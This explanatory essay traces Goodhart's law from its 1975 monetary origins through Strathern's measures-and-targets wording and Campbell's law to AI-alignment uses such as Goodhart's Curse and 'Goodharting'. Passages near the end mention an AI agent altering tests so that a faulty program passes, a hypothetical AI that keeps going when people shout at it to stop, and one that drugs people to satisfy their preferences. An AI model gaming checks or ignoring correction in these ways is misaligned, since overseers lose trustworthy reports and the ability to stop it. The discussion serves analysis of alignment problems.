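The 1975 sentence probably doesn't cover this behaviour, though, because the behaviour requires a target and a wish to look successful, and neither appears in the sentence. Goodhart wrote the entry decades later, after the proverb about measures and targets had become famous, and in it he quotes Strathern's wording as a restatement of "the same concept". He seems to have made his own claim more general by reading her version back into it.

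### When people know the formula

Nearly half a century after the Sydney conference, Goodhart helped supply the analysis his remark had lacked. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies what happens when an institution publishes a formula for judging people and those people can alter the data it uses. A lender's credit score is a typical case.

The statistician in the model starts with honestly reported data on a past group of people, including each person's outcome. She fits a formula to these data and announces it. A second group then arrives, and each member can inflate his reported characteristics at a cost that rises more and more steeply. He chooses the amount that maximizes his predicted score minus the cost. Because the statistician moves first and everyone else reacts to her choice, economists call this a Stackelberg game.

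Suppose a formula scores applicants on a single characteristic, each extra unit adds *b* = 3 points, and inflating the characteristic by *a* units costs the applicant (*c*/2)*a*², with *c* = 1.5. Adding one unit gains 3 points at a cost of 0.75, and adding two gains 6 points at a cost of 3. A third unit would add 3 more points but raise the cost by 3.75. Every applicant therefore adds *a* = *b*/*c* = 2 units, which makes every score too high by *b*²/*c* = 6 points. Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess "Goodhart bias". If the formula has several characteristics, the bias is the sum of *b*²/*c* over all of them.

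The sum of squared coefficients also appears in ridge regression, a standard machine learning method that caps this sum to keep the coefficients small, so that the formula does not fit accidental features of the old data. If the cap is *t* and all characteristics are equally hard to inflate, the bias is *t*/*c*. A tighter cap therefore reduces manipulation as well as overfitting, but it is a crude remedy because it also weakens the formula's use of genuine information.

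Hennessy and Goodhart propose a more exact correction in three steps. The statistician picks some trial coefficients. In the honest data, she replaces each person's characteristics with what that person would have reported if faced with those coefficients. She then keeps the coefficients that best predict the known outcomes from the altered data.

In the example, the correction keeps the 3 points per unit and subtracts 6 points from everyone. If the cost depends instead on the percentage by which people inflate their figures, the correction lowers the coefficient. Suppose the honest data give a coefficient of 0.75 and *c* is 1. The corrected coefficient is 0.5, the positive solution of *b* + *b*² = 0.75. Someone whose true figure is 10 then reports 15 and gets 0.5 times 15, or 7.5, which is what the formula from the honest data would have given for the true figure.

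The corrected scores are accurate, but people still incur costs to manipulate them. In the first example, the lender deducts 6 points from everyone. An applicant would lose those points by reporting honestly, so he adds his 2 units, at a cost of 3, and ends up with the score he deserved. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste and chooses a looser cap on the coefficients than would be best for society. Averaging two formulas can reduce the waste. If they use entirely different characteristics and would each cause the same amount of manipulation, averaging them cuts the cost in half.

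These results depend on knowing what manipulation costs. The formulas also assume that everyone faces the same costs, and Hennessy and Goodhart cite other research in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias completely. The equation for the corrected coefficient has no solution for some values and two for others. The results are algebraic and don't show how well a real lender could estimate the costs.

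The model also describes a milder failure than the 1975 sentence does. In the first example, every applicant adds the same 2 units, so the old formula scores them all 6 points too high but still ranks them in the right order. The correlation would weaken only if applicants differed, for instance in how easily they could inflate their figures. The applicants are also all trying to look better than they are, which was not true of the British companies that moved their cash in 1972.

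### Evidence beyond Britain

Goodhart had the impression that money equations in other countries had also failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen. In his encyclopedia entry, he adds that central banks had usually chosen the measure with the most stable relationship to incomes. He accepts there that the oil shock, the property boom and bust, and high inflation would have disturbed any such equation in 1973 and 1974, though they would not have disturbed the equations for the chosen measures more than the rest. He also quotes a remark credited to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

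The entry includes the United Kingdom among the countries that had adopted targets, although its first public figure for money growth came in 1976. There is also a statistical reason for caution. Suppose a central bank has five equally reliable measures of money. In any ten years of data, one will fit best, partly by luck, and the bank will choose it. That luck is unlikely to last, so on average the chosen measure's fit will decline the most even if nobody's behaviour has changed. The chosen measure would still be about as good as the other four, however. A proper test of Goodhart's claim would therefore have to compare how well the measures fit afterwards, as well as how far each one's fit had declined.

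Andersen made this kind of comparison for a range of developed economies in *The stability of money demand functions* (1985), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports his finding that, in each country, the measure of money that policy focused on related to the economy differently from the other measures. It interprets this as a sign that people responded differently to targeted and untargeted money.

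This is better evidence than the failure of a single equation, because an oil shock or a recession should affect every measure in the same country. But it is not a clean test, because central banks had chosen their targets for a reason. The targeted measure may have been unusual from the start, so a difference in its relationship does not necessarily mean that the relationship collapsed. Andersen begins by noting that economists had not agreed on whether the demand for money was stable at all.

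Academic work on the United States had taken up the law by the mid-1980s. In *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*, Evans (1985) examined the country's record on money and output. For a time, the Federal Reserve used its money growth targets to guide policy, but it later came to ignore them. In *Money, Income, and Prices After the 1980s*, Friedman and Kuttner found that adding data from the 1980s sharply weakened the earlier evidence of a relationship between money and either incomes or prices. When they used only data from 1970 onwards, the evidence disappeared.

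The timing is consistent with Goodhart's claim, since the relationship failed while the Federal Reserve was using it. But the timing is little help in explaining why it failed. Officials stopped paying attention to money partly because the relationship had broken down, so a breakdown can cause a change of policy as well as result from one. Much else about American finance also changed in the same years.

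Some money equations have survived far greater upheavals. Kia (2002), in *Interest-Free and Interest-Bearing Money Demand*, used quarterly data for Iran from 1966 to 1998, a period that includes the 1979 revolution. Demand for money that pays no interest was stable in both the short and the long run, while demand for interest-bearing money was not. In Britain, too, the equation for M1 held up better than the one for M3. Banks can attract deposits by changing the interest they pay, but they can't do this with banknotes. If this explains the difference, a money equation's stability depends less on whether officials use it than on whether anyone can change the terms on which people hold the money.

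### Hand-washing and other survivors

*Two versions of Goodhart's Law*, a post on an economics blog, calls the 1975 wording "obviously false". Frequent hand-washing was associated with less infectious disease before governments required food workers to wash their hands, and it still is. People also drive less when petrol becomes more expensive, even when the cause is a tax. The post gives no figures, but both relationships are hard to doubt. They also count against the qualified wording "will tend to", because neither tends to fail under pressure.

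The best reply starts from Steele, who restricts the law to regularities that depend on the institutions of their time. In his example, couples buy wedding rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in one year help to predict births a year or so later. A government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would be disappointed, because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation reflects a custom that couples can drop. By contrast, soap removes germs under any institutions, and the germs do not react to the regulation.

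On this reading, the cases differ because hand-washing causes the fall in disease, while ring sales do not cause births. Causality has also become an issue in AI research on the law. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call it a central question in attempts to state the law formally, although they start from Strathern's wording.

A regularity can fail even when it is causal. A tax credit causes companies to invest, but by Lucas's calculation the effect could be seven times larger under one policy than under another. Regularities in human behaviour don't always fail, though. The petrol tax works because drivers respond to the price at the pump, and the tax raises that price. If the government had tried to reduce traffic by closing petrol stations, on the grounds that places with fewer stations have fewer cars, drivers could have filled up elsewhere. So a regularity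 should survive if the method of control does not disturb whatever produced it.

The blog post accepts a narrower version of the law, in which financial assets become unreliable as indicators of economic trends once the government tries to regulate them. It says this can happen without anyone anticipating the policy, so long as the policy is effective, and compares it to "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the room stays at 20 degrees. Because the thermostat works so well, a visitor who recorded the fuel and the room temperature would find no correlation between them, and might conclude that the boiler does not heat the house. The correlation between hand-washing and disease could disappear in the same way, because if every kitchen complied fully there would be no differences in washing to compare with differences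 in disease.

The post applies this to a proposal by the American central banker Narayana Kocherlakota that the Federal Reserve should set policy by the inflation forecasts implied in financial prices. Traders form those forecasts partly by guessing what the Fed will do. If the Fed followed the forecasts mechanically, the prices would mostly reflect its own expected decisions, which it already knows better than the traders do. The Fed would then learn less from the prices about the rest of the economy.

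If the law is narrowed in these ways to the claim that regularities fail when someone removes the conditions they depend on, nobody could disagree with it, and it would be of little use. It still has some content because the people relying on a regularity often do not know what those conditions are. The Bank of England, for example, learned how much its M3 equation depended on the banks' cartel only after the cartel had gone.

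## How the remark became a saying about measures and targets

Journalists had begun to simplify Goodhart's remark well before anyone applied it to universities. The Spectator's 1986 summary was already about a single statistic instead of a statistical regularity. The column ended by joking that the Chancellor had just given sterling M3 "a ludicrous target to which nobody will pay the slightest attention", so by Goodhart's law the measure would soon be as good as gold. Later wordings left out the sensible condition in this joke, that a target does nothing to a measure unless somebody acts on it.

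Other summaries still treated the law as a fact about finance. The 1990–91 edition of Pears Cyclopaedia, a British reference book, explained the law as a result of how easily financial institutions can "devise new types of financial assets". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, quotes this explanation on a web page where he collected versions of the law.

### Hoskin on accountability

The wording about measures and targets came from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), he stated "Goodhart's Law" as the principle that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and called it one of the overriding laws of the age. He did not claim the sentence as his own.

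Hoskin was trying to explain accountability, which he distinguished from responsibility. A responsible person answers for defined duties and takes proper care of what an owner has entrusted to him. Accountability involves more, and Hoskin thought that Goodhart's law followed inevitably from it. In Strathern's (1997) summary of his argument, accountability arose when people began to equate improvement with a measurable increase, which conflated what is with what ought to be. For example, a steward's accounts might describe an estate as having produced 400 bushels of wheat. If the owner therefore expects 420 next year, the same record has become a standard for judging the steward.

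Hoskin traced the phrase "the awful idea of accountability" to Britain around 1800, but he had already looked for the origins of the practice in a much earlier period. In *Accounting and the Examination*, Hoskin and Macve (1986) asked why accounting techniques developed in the late Middle Ages but became nearly universal only in the nineteenth century. They drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of "power-knowledge", the idea that ways of knowing about people are also ways of controlling them. Their answer to both parts of the question began with medieval universities and their examinations. On this view, modern accounting developed partly from examination marks, so Hoskin was not stretching a monetary principle to cover education.

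### Strathern on universities

Marilyn Strathern's paper began as a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, in March 1997. Her subject was the "audit explosion", the rapid spread of procedures for evaluating performance. Official bodies were now examining British universities, which had long examined their own students. The Committee of Vice-Chancellors and Principals had carried out an academic audit of Cambridge in 1992.

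The Unintended Consequences blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reprints much of the history of examinations that Strathern used in her argument. Cambridge developed written and oral examinations in the eighteenth century, and in 1792 someone proposed marking every answer numerically so that examiners could name the best candidate "Number One". Strathern thought that numbers changed what people expected of one another: "If human performance could be measured, then targets could be set and aimed for." The saying about measures and targets is part of this argument and comes just before her example of degree results.

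Strathern credits Hoskin with calling the principle Goodhart's law. Her reference list includes Hoskin's chapter "and references therein", but nothing by Goodhart. The saying therefore takes its name and its concern with control from Goodhart, nearly all of its content from Hoskin, and its memorable wording from Strathern. Goodhart later accepted her version as a restatement of his idea.

Her brief account of the monetary original differs from what Goodhart wrote. She describes it as an observation that instruments of monetary control lead people to invent other devices for monetary flexibility. This fits the corset, the control on bank deposits that pushed lending outside the banks, better than it fits the money equations. It is also close to the explanation in Pears.

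The rest of Strathern's paper goes beyond unreliable numbers to argue that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". The Teaching Quality Assessment, an official review of each department, looked at procedures for teaching and examining more than at what students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise did rate research, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture", which Strathern compared to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils to the exam.

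Strathern made the practical side of this complaint in *Missing the target*, a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement. She objected to a scheme of "useful indicators" for research and teaching because such procedures create work of their own. She argued that institutions would put resources into performing well on the indicators, and that the administrators who did this work would be neither teaching nor researching. Strathern (2000) later wrote in *The Tyranny of Transparency* that audit appears to test academics' performance, although "everyone knows" that it tests how well their activities lend themselves to auditing.

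### What a 2.1 tells an employer

British universities usually divide honours degrees into firsts, upper seconds (2.1s), lower seconds (2.2s) and thirds. Strathern observed that the more a 2.1 "becomes an expectation, the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". She was describing how the grade loses one particular use, telling students apart.

The size of that loss can be calculated in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of students reach a pass mark, then learning whether a given student reached it provides, on average,

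*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

These figures are hypothetical. If half of the students get a 2.1 or better, *H* is 1 bit. If 90 per cent do, it is 0.47 bits. In the second case, an employer who learns that an applicant got a 2.1 or better gains only 0.15 bits, because that was already likely. Learning that an applicant fell below a 2.1 provides 3.32 bits, but this happens only one time in ten.

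This can happen without cheating or lenient marking. Suppose ten students would have scored 52, 54, 56, 57, 59, 61, 63, 64, 66 and 68. A 2.1 requires 60, so five of them would get one. Their department then improves its teaching, and every mark rises by 7 points solely because the students learn more. Now nine of the ten have at least 60. The better teaching has removed more than half the information an employer gets from asking, "Do you have a 2.1 or better?"

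The examination in this example is as accurate as before, and the marks still put the students in the same order, so an employer who asked for them would have lost nothing. If a first requires 70, four students now have firsts, and the full set of degree classes provides about 1.36 bits of information, up from 1. The employer's difficulty comes from relying on a single threshold that most applicants have passed.

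*University degrees*, a news article about the classification system, discusses employers who begin by rejecting everyone without a 2.1. It reports that the share of candidates reaching that level rose from 61 to 66 per cent in the years after 2007/08. By the formula above, this reduced the information in the threshold slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92 bits. The article suggests an innocent explanation, that students worked harder to meet the employers' benchmark and academics told them how to turn a 2.2 performance into a 2.1. We can't tell from the two percentages whether this is right, because more generous examiners could have produced the same rise.

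The Office for Students, the regulator of universities in England, tries to separate these explanations by comparing any increase in firsts and 2.1s with what students' qualifications on entry would predict. HEPI's *Why we should continue to measure ‘grade inflation’* (2024) complains more broadly that universities seem not to be expected to add any value. If a university taught better, its students would do better than predicted, and the regulator's comparison would show the same unexplained rise as if examiners had marked more leniently.

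The formula also shows a limit to Strathern's claim. *H* is greatest when half of the students reach the mark, so a grade discriminates better as the share of students who get it rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and worse only beyond that. *H* also measures only how much the results vary, not whether they vary with ability. If half of a class got a 2.1 by buying their essays, the grade would still carry 1 bit, but it would be a poor guide to who understood the subject.

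A university could keep the grade informative by giving a 2.1 or better to the same proportion of students every year. Wonkhe, a British website on higher education policy, objects that two graduates with identical marks could then receive different degrees because one had stronger classmates. Fixing the proportion would also hide real improvement and make new teaching methods harder to evaluate. Universities could still use the grade to rank students, but not to show whether students in general had learned more.

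Which of these uses matters depends on the subject. Times Higher Education predicted that degree classification would become self-defeating once a 2.1 was the norm, because employers would demand another way to choose between applicants. It also noted that universities do not classify medical degrees, where competence really matters. If every new doctor passes a demanding final examination, the results are useless for ranking them, but patients mainly want all their doctors to be competent.

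### What the new wording changed

| | Goodhart's formulation | Strathern's formulation |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | A relationship between quantities | A single measure |
| Whose situation it describes | A policymaker trying to steer an economy | A person or institution under assessment |
| What the figures were for | Predicting one quantity from another | Evaluating performance |
| How often the failure occurs | It "will tend to" occur | Always, once the measure is a target |

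A claim about a relationship is easier to check than a claim about a measure. Hacche could compare the M3 equation's predictions with the money stock that followed. It is harder to check whether a degree is a "good" measure, because "good" could mean that it ranks students well or that it certifies what they know.

The people in the two statements also have different interests. No one judged British companies by M3 in 1972, whereas students care a great deal about their degree class. Once the law is about people who want a good result, connecting it with gaming is natural, since gaming means getting around the rules or exploiting loose definitions to look better.

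Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, point out that the word "gaming" does not appear in Goodhart's original formulation. The word seems to have entered or re-entered use in economics and public administration in the early 2000s. They still think the effect that Goodhart and others describe arises at least partly because the incentives for reporting a figure change. This explanation fits a hospital with a waiting-time target, but there is no sign that misreporting caused the M3 equation to fail.

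The move from prediction to evaluation matters because an evaluation affects the person being evaluated. An economist can re-estimate an equation that has stopped working. Employers can also find another test if too many applicants have a 2.1, but the students will already have spent three years working towards that grade.

The claim also became more absolute. Goodhart wrote "will tend to", but Hoskin wrote "every measure", and Strathern's "when" is just as general. Strathern's version is milder in one respect, since a measure that has ceased to be good could be mediocre, while Hoskin's has become bad. Hood and Piotrowska make the claim more absolute even when quoting the 1975 sentence directly, with "will start to collapse" in place of "will tend to collapse". Taken literally, the newer statements are false if even one measure remains good after becoming a target. The doctors' examination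 is a plausible example, provided that it tests what doctors need to know and the examiners keep the standard constant.

McIntyre describes Strathern's restatement as more succinct and more general. It covers subjects that Goodhart never discussed, such as examinations, but not the case that prompted his remark, because M3 had no published target when its equation failed. Some economists kept the older meaning, as Steele did two years after Strathern's paper.

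### Campbell, Ravetz and the question of priority

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had meanwhile stated a law of his own. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator will come under "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" whatever social processes people use it to monitor.

Campbell's discussion of school tests, which *Goodhart's law and the BS test* quotes in full, has the same structure. He accepted that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but said that when scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose their value as indicators and distort education. He thought that similar biases affected tests used within courses or for admission. The part about lost value is very close to the saying that Hoskin and Strathern published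 some twenty years later, and it even concerns examinations. Strathern does not cite Campbell, so the resemblance does not show that she borrowed from him.

A grimmer example comes from the Vietnam War. *Campbell's Law*, a scholarly article, recounts that the American administration replaced its wildly unrealistic estimates of enemy casualties with counts of enemy bodies. Campbell argued that this change contributed to the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. On his account, the body count helped change what soldiers did, as well as misleading the people who read it as a false estimate would.

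Jeff Rodamar argued in a 2018 letter to the statistics magazine *Significance* that Campbell deserves priority over Goodhart because versions of Campbell's law date back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell's law "arguably" came first, while Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first". The case for Campbell depends on the earlier versions, because his passage on achievement tests dates from 1976, a year after Goodhart spoke in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia also dates the printed conference papers to 1976.

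Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, had made a related point in his 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*. He wrote that when a task has complex or subtle goals, skilled people can pursue their own aims at the expense of the work they are supposed to do. He did not state this as a law, and the goals he had in mind need not be measured by a number. But if an employer judges the work by a number, his argument leads to much the same conclusion as Campbell's.

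Neither man was the first to notice that people manipulate targets. Hood and Piotrowska list studies of Soviet planning by Joseph Berliner and Alec Nove from 1957, and mention later research on American aircraft production targets in the 1940s. Their best-known example is a 1950s cartoon from the Soviet magazine Krokodil, in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. They count this as gaming because the nail is real and breaks no rule, but is not what the people who set the target wanted.

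Who came first therefore depends on the claim. Observers of Soviet industry described the manipulation of targets well before Campbell, Ravetz or Goodhart. If Rodamar's dates are right, Campbell stated a general law about indicators and corruption before Goodhart. Neither Campbell's law nor Ravetz's argument includes Goodhart's claim that a statistical regularity will fail when policymakers rely on it, even if everyone is honest. The dispute over priority arises largely because the saying that carries Goodhart's name is closer to Campbell's law than to Goodhart's own sentence.

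### Campbell and the verb "to Goodhart"

Manheim describes Campbell as studying how people in a system try to exploit its metrics, and Goodhart as noticing that inferences about a system break down when its rules change. By that description, Campbell is closer to the way AI researchers use Goodhart's name. "Goodharting" requires an agent that acts on a proxy and a goal that the action fails to serve, and only Campbell's law includes these. For example, an AI agent that alters a faulty program's tests so that they pass has corrupted an indicator without fixing the program.

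People in software have made a similar observation about their own industry. The blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, by alexwlchan, quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks: "I think most of the time we mean Campbell's law." The post contrasts Goodhart's concern about the value of a measure with Campbell's about social pressure and corruption. However, it uses Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, which makes the two laws look more alike than the 1975 sentence would.

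One of Manheim's examples fits both Campbell's law and the AI verb "Goodharting". A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Pupils then ask questions to earn marks, which takes time away from learning. The number of questions, which was a proxy for learning, rises while learning itself suffers, even though no one has lied or falsified anything.

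Campbell's law fits the broader sense of the verb less well, which some writers use for any loss from optimising a proxy. Manheim also considers colleges that choose applicants with the highest school grades. Pupils who take easier classes tend to get higher grades, so the colleges may end up with students who care more about grades than about learning. He notes that this can happen even if no pupil changes his behaviour because of the policy. The colleges then lose by selecting hard on a proxy, although no pressure has corrupted the grades or the teaching behind them.

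## How the name became a verb in AI research

LessWrong users were discussing Goodhart's law years before anyone there seems to have used "Goodhart" as a verb. On 13 March 2010 the user blogospheroid posted *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, which took its wording of the law from Wikipedia: once a social or economic measure becomes a target for policy, it loses the information content that qualified it for that role. The post is mostly about organisations. A superior wants some goal *G* that is hard to put into words, so she tells her subordinates to pursue *G\**, which has so far been correlated with *G*. The subordinates try everything to raise *G\**, those who care only about *G\** outcompete those who try to serve both, and eventually the correlation breaks down.

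One commenter applied this to "friendly AI", meaning an AI that reliably acts in people's interests. *G* is friendliness, and *G\** is whatever definition of it the programmers write down. The commenter thought avoiding a Goodhart effect was "pretty much the core of the friendliness problem". The standard example was an AI that is supposed to make people smile but instead fills the world with microscopic smiling faces.

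Another commenter doubted that the correlation has to break down. If officials judge nail factories by the number of nails, every factory will switch to tiny nails. But the factory that makes the most nails will still have the most valuable output, so the number of nails can track value across factories as well as it did before, even though the factories are producing less value than they could. On this view, the law as quoted was about lost information, while the actual complaint was that people were doing the wrong thing.

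A third commenter came close to inventing a verb for that complaint, writing that a country that cares only about its gross domestic product could let the quality of life decline, and so "we can G\* ourselves" into poverty. This verb comes from the symbol, not from Goodhart's name, but it already describes someone pursuing a proxy and neglecting the goal.

The earliest dated use of "Goodharting" found so far comes nine years later, in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). That paper uses the word without explaining it, so people had very likely been using it for some time. The name's meaning had changed a good deal during those nine years, mostly in 2017.

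### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the reference site Arbital, is undated, but a post that builds on it was online by 3 October 2017. It gives the proverb about measures and targets as "a standard formulation" of the law and the 1975 sentence, with "when" in place of "once", as the original. It does not mention any difference between the proverb and the sentence. Both of its examples involve people responding to a rule. In one, regulators require banks to hold 3 per cent capital by some exact definition, and accountants rearrange the balance sheet to fit it. In the other, IBM paid programmers for each line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to their productivity.

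Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with a statistical effect that occurs even when no one responds to the measure. Suppose several people bid for an item worth $10, and each is as likely to overestimate its value as to underestimate it. The winner is probably someone who overestimated, so winners tend to overpay even though the bids are right on average. In 2006, Smith and Winkler described the optimizer's curse, which extends this to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest.

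The error grows with the number of options. If every option is really worth $10 and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2, the highest estimate will average about $12.30 with five options, $15 with a hundred, and $16.50 with a thousand.

This does no harm if the options are all equally good, but Yudkowsky also gives an example in which they are not. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would each lose $20, but their value is much harder to assess, and the standard deviation is $100. The highest of these five estimates will average about $96. Someone who picks the highest of all ten estimates will therefore choose a losing action about nine times out of ten, because the highest estimate tends to be one of the least reliable.

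Goodhart's Curse applies this to an AI, where *V* is people's true values and *U* is the measure that the AI maximises. Even if *U* is correct on average, mistakes are unusually common among its high values, so an AI that searches hard for those values will tend to find cases where *U* is much higher than *V*. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities and can exploit smaller mistakes in *U*. Yudkowsky describes the AI as optimising "neutrally", because it only looks for high values of *U*. It is not like an evil genie that knows what people want and looks for a way to deny it to them.

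Yudkowsky argues that having the AI treat *U* as a provisional estimate and keep learning does not fully solve the problem, because the programmers still have to specify what it should learn about, which he calls *T*. Learning brings *U* closer to *T*, but it cannot correct a mistake in *T* itself. Suppose the programmers define human values in terms of the human brain, and the best possible outcome under that definition is giving everyone heroin. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain about *T* and takes notice when people warn it not to kill the cat. Once it has scanned a brain and learned exactly which outcomes rank highest under *T*, people shouting at it to stop no longer tell it anything new about *T*, so it carries on.

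Another remedy is to use statistics to discount estimates that are too good to be true. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the true values of the options follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is off by exactly 10, equally likely to be too high or too low. An option that measures 10.3 is then almost certainly worth 0.3, and one that measures −8 is almost certainly worth 2. Choosing the highest measurement would select the first option, but someone who knows how the errors work would pick the second. This remedy requires correct beliefs about the errors, and Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find whatever flaws those beliefs contain.

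How much damage the curse does depends on how the errors are distributed. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for it, and he credits Scott Garrabrant with a case in which it is fairly mild. Suppose that *U* is the sum of *V* and an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest *U* among a thousand options will be about 4.6. On average half of that is error, so the chosen option will have a *V* of about 2.3, while the highest *V* among the thousand would be about 3.2. A random choice would have an expected *V* of 0, and nobody who knew only *U* could expect to do better than 2.3.

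The optimizer's curse alone leads to disappointment. A disaster requires something more, such as a group of terrible options that the measure scores very inaccurately, as in the example with the ten actions. The statistics do not settle whether a real AI would face such options. Some writers still regard the argument as close to decisive. In August 2019 Gordon Seidoh Worley wrote in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* that, because of the curse, most existing proposals for aligning AI with human values would probably fail "in the limit of optimization pressure". He suggested that people who still worked on them either expected AI to advance slowly enough for them to correct mistakes, or did not appreciate the force of the argument.

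### From the curse to the taxonomy

Garrabrant's post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* was online by October 2017. It describes three mechanisms behind the curse and lists Goodhart's law as one of several related concepts, along with overfitting and regression to the mean. Garrabrant thought the original law was mainly due to the third mechanism, in which another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends.

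Garrabrant replaced this post on 30 December 2017 with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which opens by quoting the 1975 sentence and claims that it describes more than one phenomenon. There are now four mechanisms, which he presents as ways Goodhart's law works, whereas the earlier post was about Yudkowsky's curse. The optimizer's curse, which Yudkowsky had needed to add to the law, became an example of it, so a person who honestly estimates the value of ten options and picks the best-looking one is subject to a "Goodhart" effect, even though there is no policy, no target and nobody reacting to her choice. The name also became a common noun that takes an adjective, as in "Extremal Goodhart".

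The taxonomy does not mention that this goes beyond what Goodhart said. It repeats that the adversarial kind, which involves an exploiting agent, is the main mechanism behind the original law. That is hard to reconcile with the British evidence, because the companies that moved their money in 1972 had no interest in M3. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, an explanatory article on the company's blog, instead says that Goodhart meant the causal kind, in which an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. This fits the 1971 banking reform better, although the article also presents the proverb about measures and targets as Goodhart's 1975 formulation.

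David Manheim and Garrabrant developed the four kinds into a paper, first released in March 2018. Its first paragraph describes the problem as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful", which they say is sometimes called Goodhart's law. A footnote there quotes the 1975 sentence and gives the clearest warning in any of these texts that the law's meaning has changed. In it, they write that people have interpreted the law very broadly, and that the paper's categories "do not match what was originally discussed" because nobody had set out the original ideas formally. They add that the Lucas critique and Campbell's law also began as specific claims and have been stretched, and they promise a separate paper on how all these ideas relate to the four categories.

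The main text then defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the optimiser's goal and its proxy to collapse. Like Goodhart's sentence, this describes a relationship that collapses, but it replaces control with optimisation and "any observed statistical regularity" with the link between a proxy and a goal. Hacche's money equation would qualify only if the Bank was using M3 as a proxy for something it wanted. The definition is also an awkward fit for the optimizer's curse. In the example with a thousand options, error makes up half of a high score on average, but it also makes up half of a moderate score, so the statistical relationship has not collapsed.

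LessWrong's definition changed in the same direction. An early version of its wiki page said that an indicator of success loses its information content once it becomes a target of "a social or economic policy". Later editors replaced that phrase with "optimization pressure". They also described Garrabrant's four categories as "four kinds of Goodharting", a word he had not used for them in his taxonomy.

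### "Goodharting" from 2019

*Embedded Agency* surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Abram Demski and Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They quote the 1975 sentence accurately, but they use "Goodhart's law" to mean that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want, which is essentially Yudkowsky's curse. They cite the 2018 paper for the four mechanisms but do not repeat that paper's warning.

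Demski and Garrabrant use the word "Goodharting" when they discuss an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences. If a drug existed that made people want only more of it, the AI could make its task much easier by giving everyone the drug. Demski and Garrabrant are not sure whether this is "one of the four types of Goodharting, or a fifth", or something else. They use the word as a noun for a kind of failure, whether or not a scheming agent is involved.

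By January 2020 the word was familiar enough to use in a title, *When Goodharting Is Optimal*. The paper argues that some behaviour that looks like a clear example of Goodharting is the best available. It also uses the participle, in "Goodharted results". It describes a robot that can move between two squares. The correct reward has a 50.1 per cent chance of being one point for each turn on the left square, and a 49.9 per cent chance of being one point for each turn on the right.

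Over a hundred turns, ignoring travel time, a robot that stays on the left can expect 50.1 points, while one that divides its time equally is certain to get 50. Staying on the left seems perverse, since the robot risks getting nothing for the sake of an expected gain of 0.1 points, but it maximizes the expected reward as stated. The post suggests that people fear such results because they implicitly know something important about the rewards that they have failed to include. For example, they may think that the first fifty points matter much more than the next fifty, which the robot cannot take into account unless somebody tells it.

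Synthesis AI's article is more recent, since it discusses research from 2024. It writes "goodharting" without a capital letter, as in "boycotting", and defines it broadly as system behaviour that follows from optimising a proxy. It also gives the verb an object when it describes one kind of solution as "goodharting a 'proxy metric'". An example is a program that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by reading a mark that each hospital stamped on its images. The mark was a useful clue because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, but the program failed on images from elsewhere. The article's term covers this case even though the program was only fitting the data that its designers had supplied.

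Elsewhere the same article uses the word in a narrower sense. It describes specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose, as "straightforward goodharting". A reader with this sense in mind could easily think that the X-ray program was deliberately exploiting a loophole.

### What the verb adds

Neither of the older statements specifies who was responsible for the failure, but the verb "to Goodhart" needs a subject. In the British case, it is hard to name anyone who "Goodharted" M3 in 1972, because the banks, the companies and the Bank of England were all pursuing aims other than raising it. The verb therefore does not fit the episode, although Goodhart's formulation describes it reasonably well.

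When writers say who Goodharted, they can often choose whom to name. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the optimiser is also the one whose goal suffers. The same is true in *The natural state is goodhart*, whose writer chased the mentor's snaps and failed to solve the problem. With AI systems, the optimiser is usually not the one whose goal suffers. If an agent alters a program's tests so that they pass, a writer could say that the agent Goodharted the tests, or that the company Goodharted by choosing a test score as its measure and training the agent to maximise it. Both describe the same event, but the first suggests that the agent needs correcting and the second that the company should have chosen a better measure.

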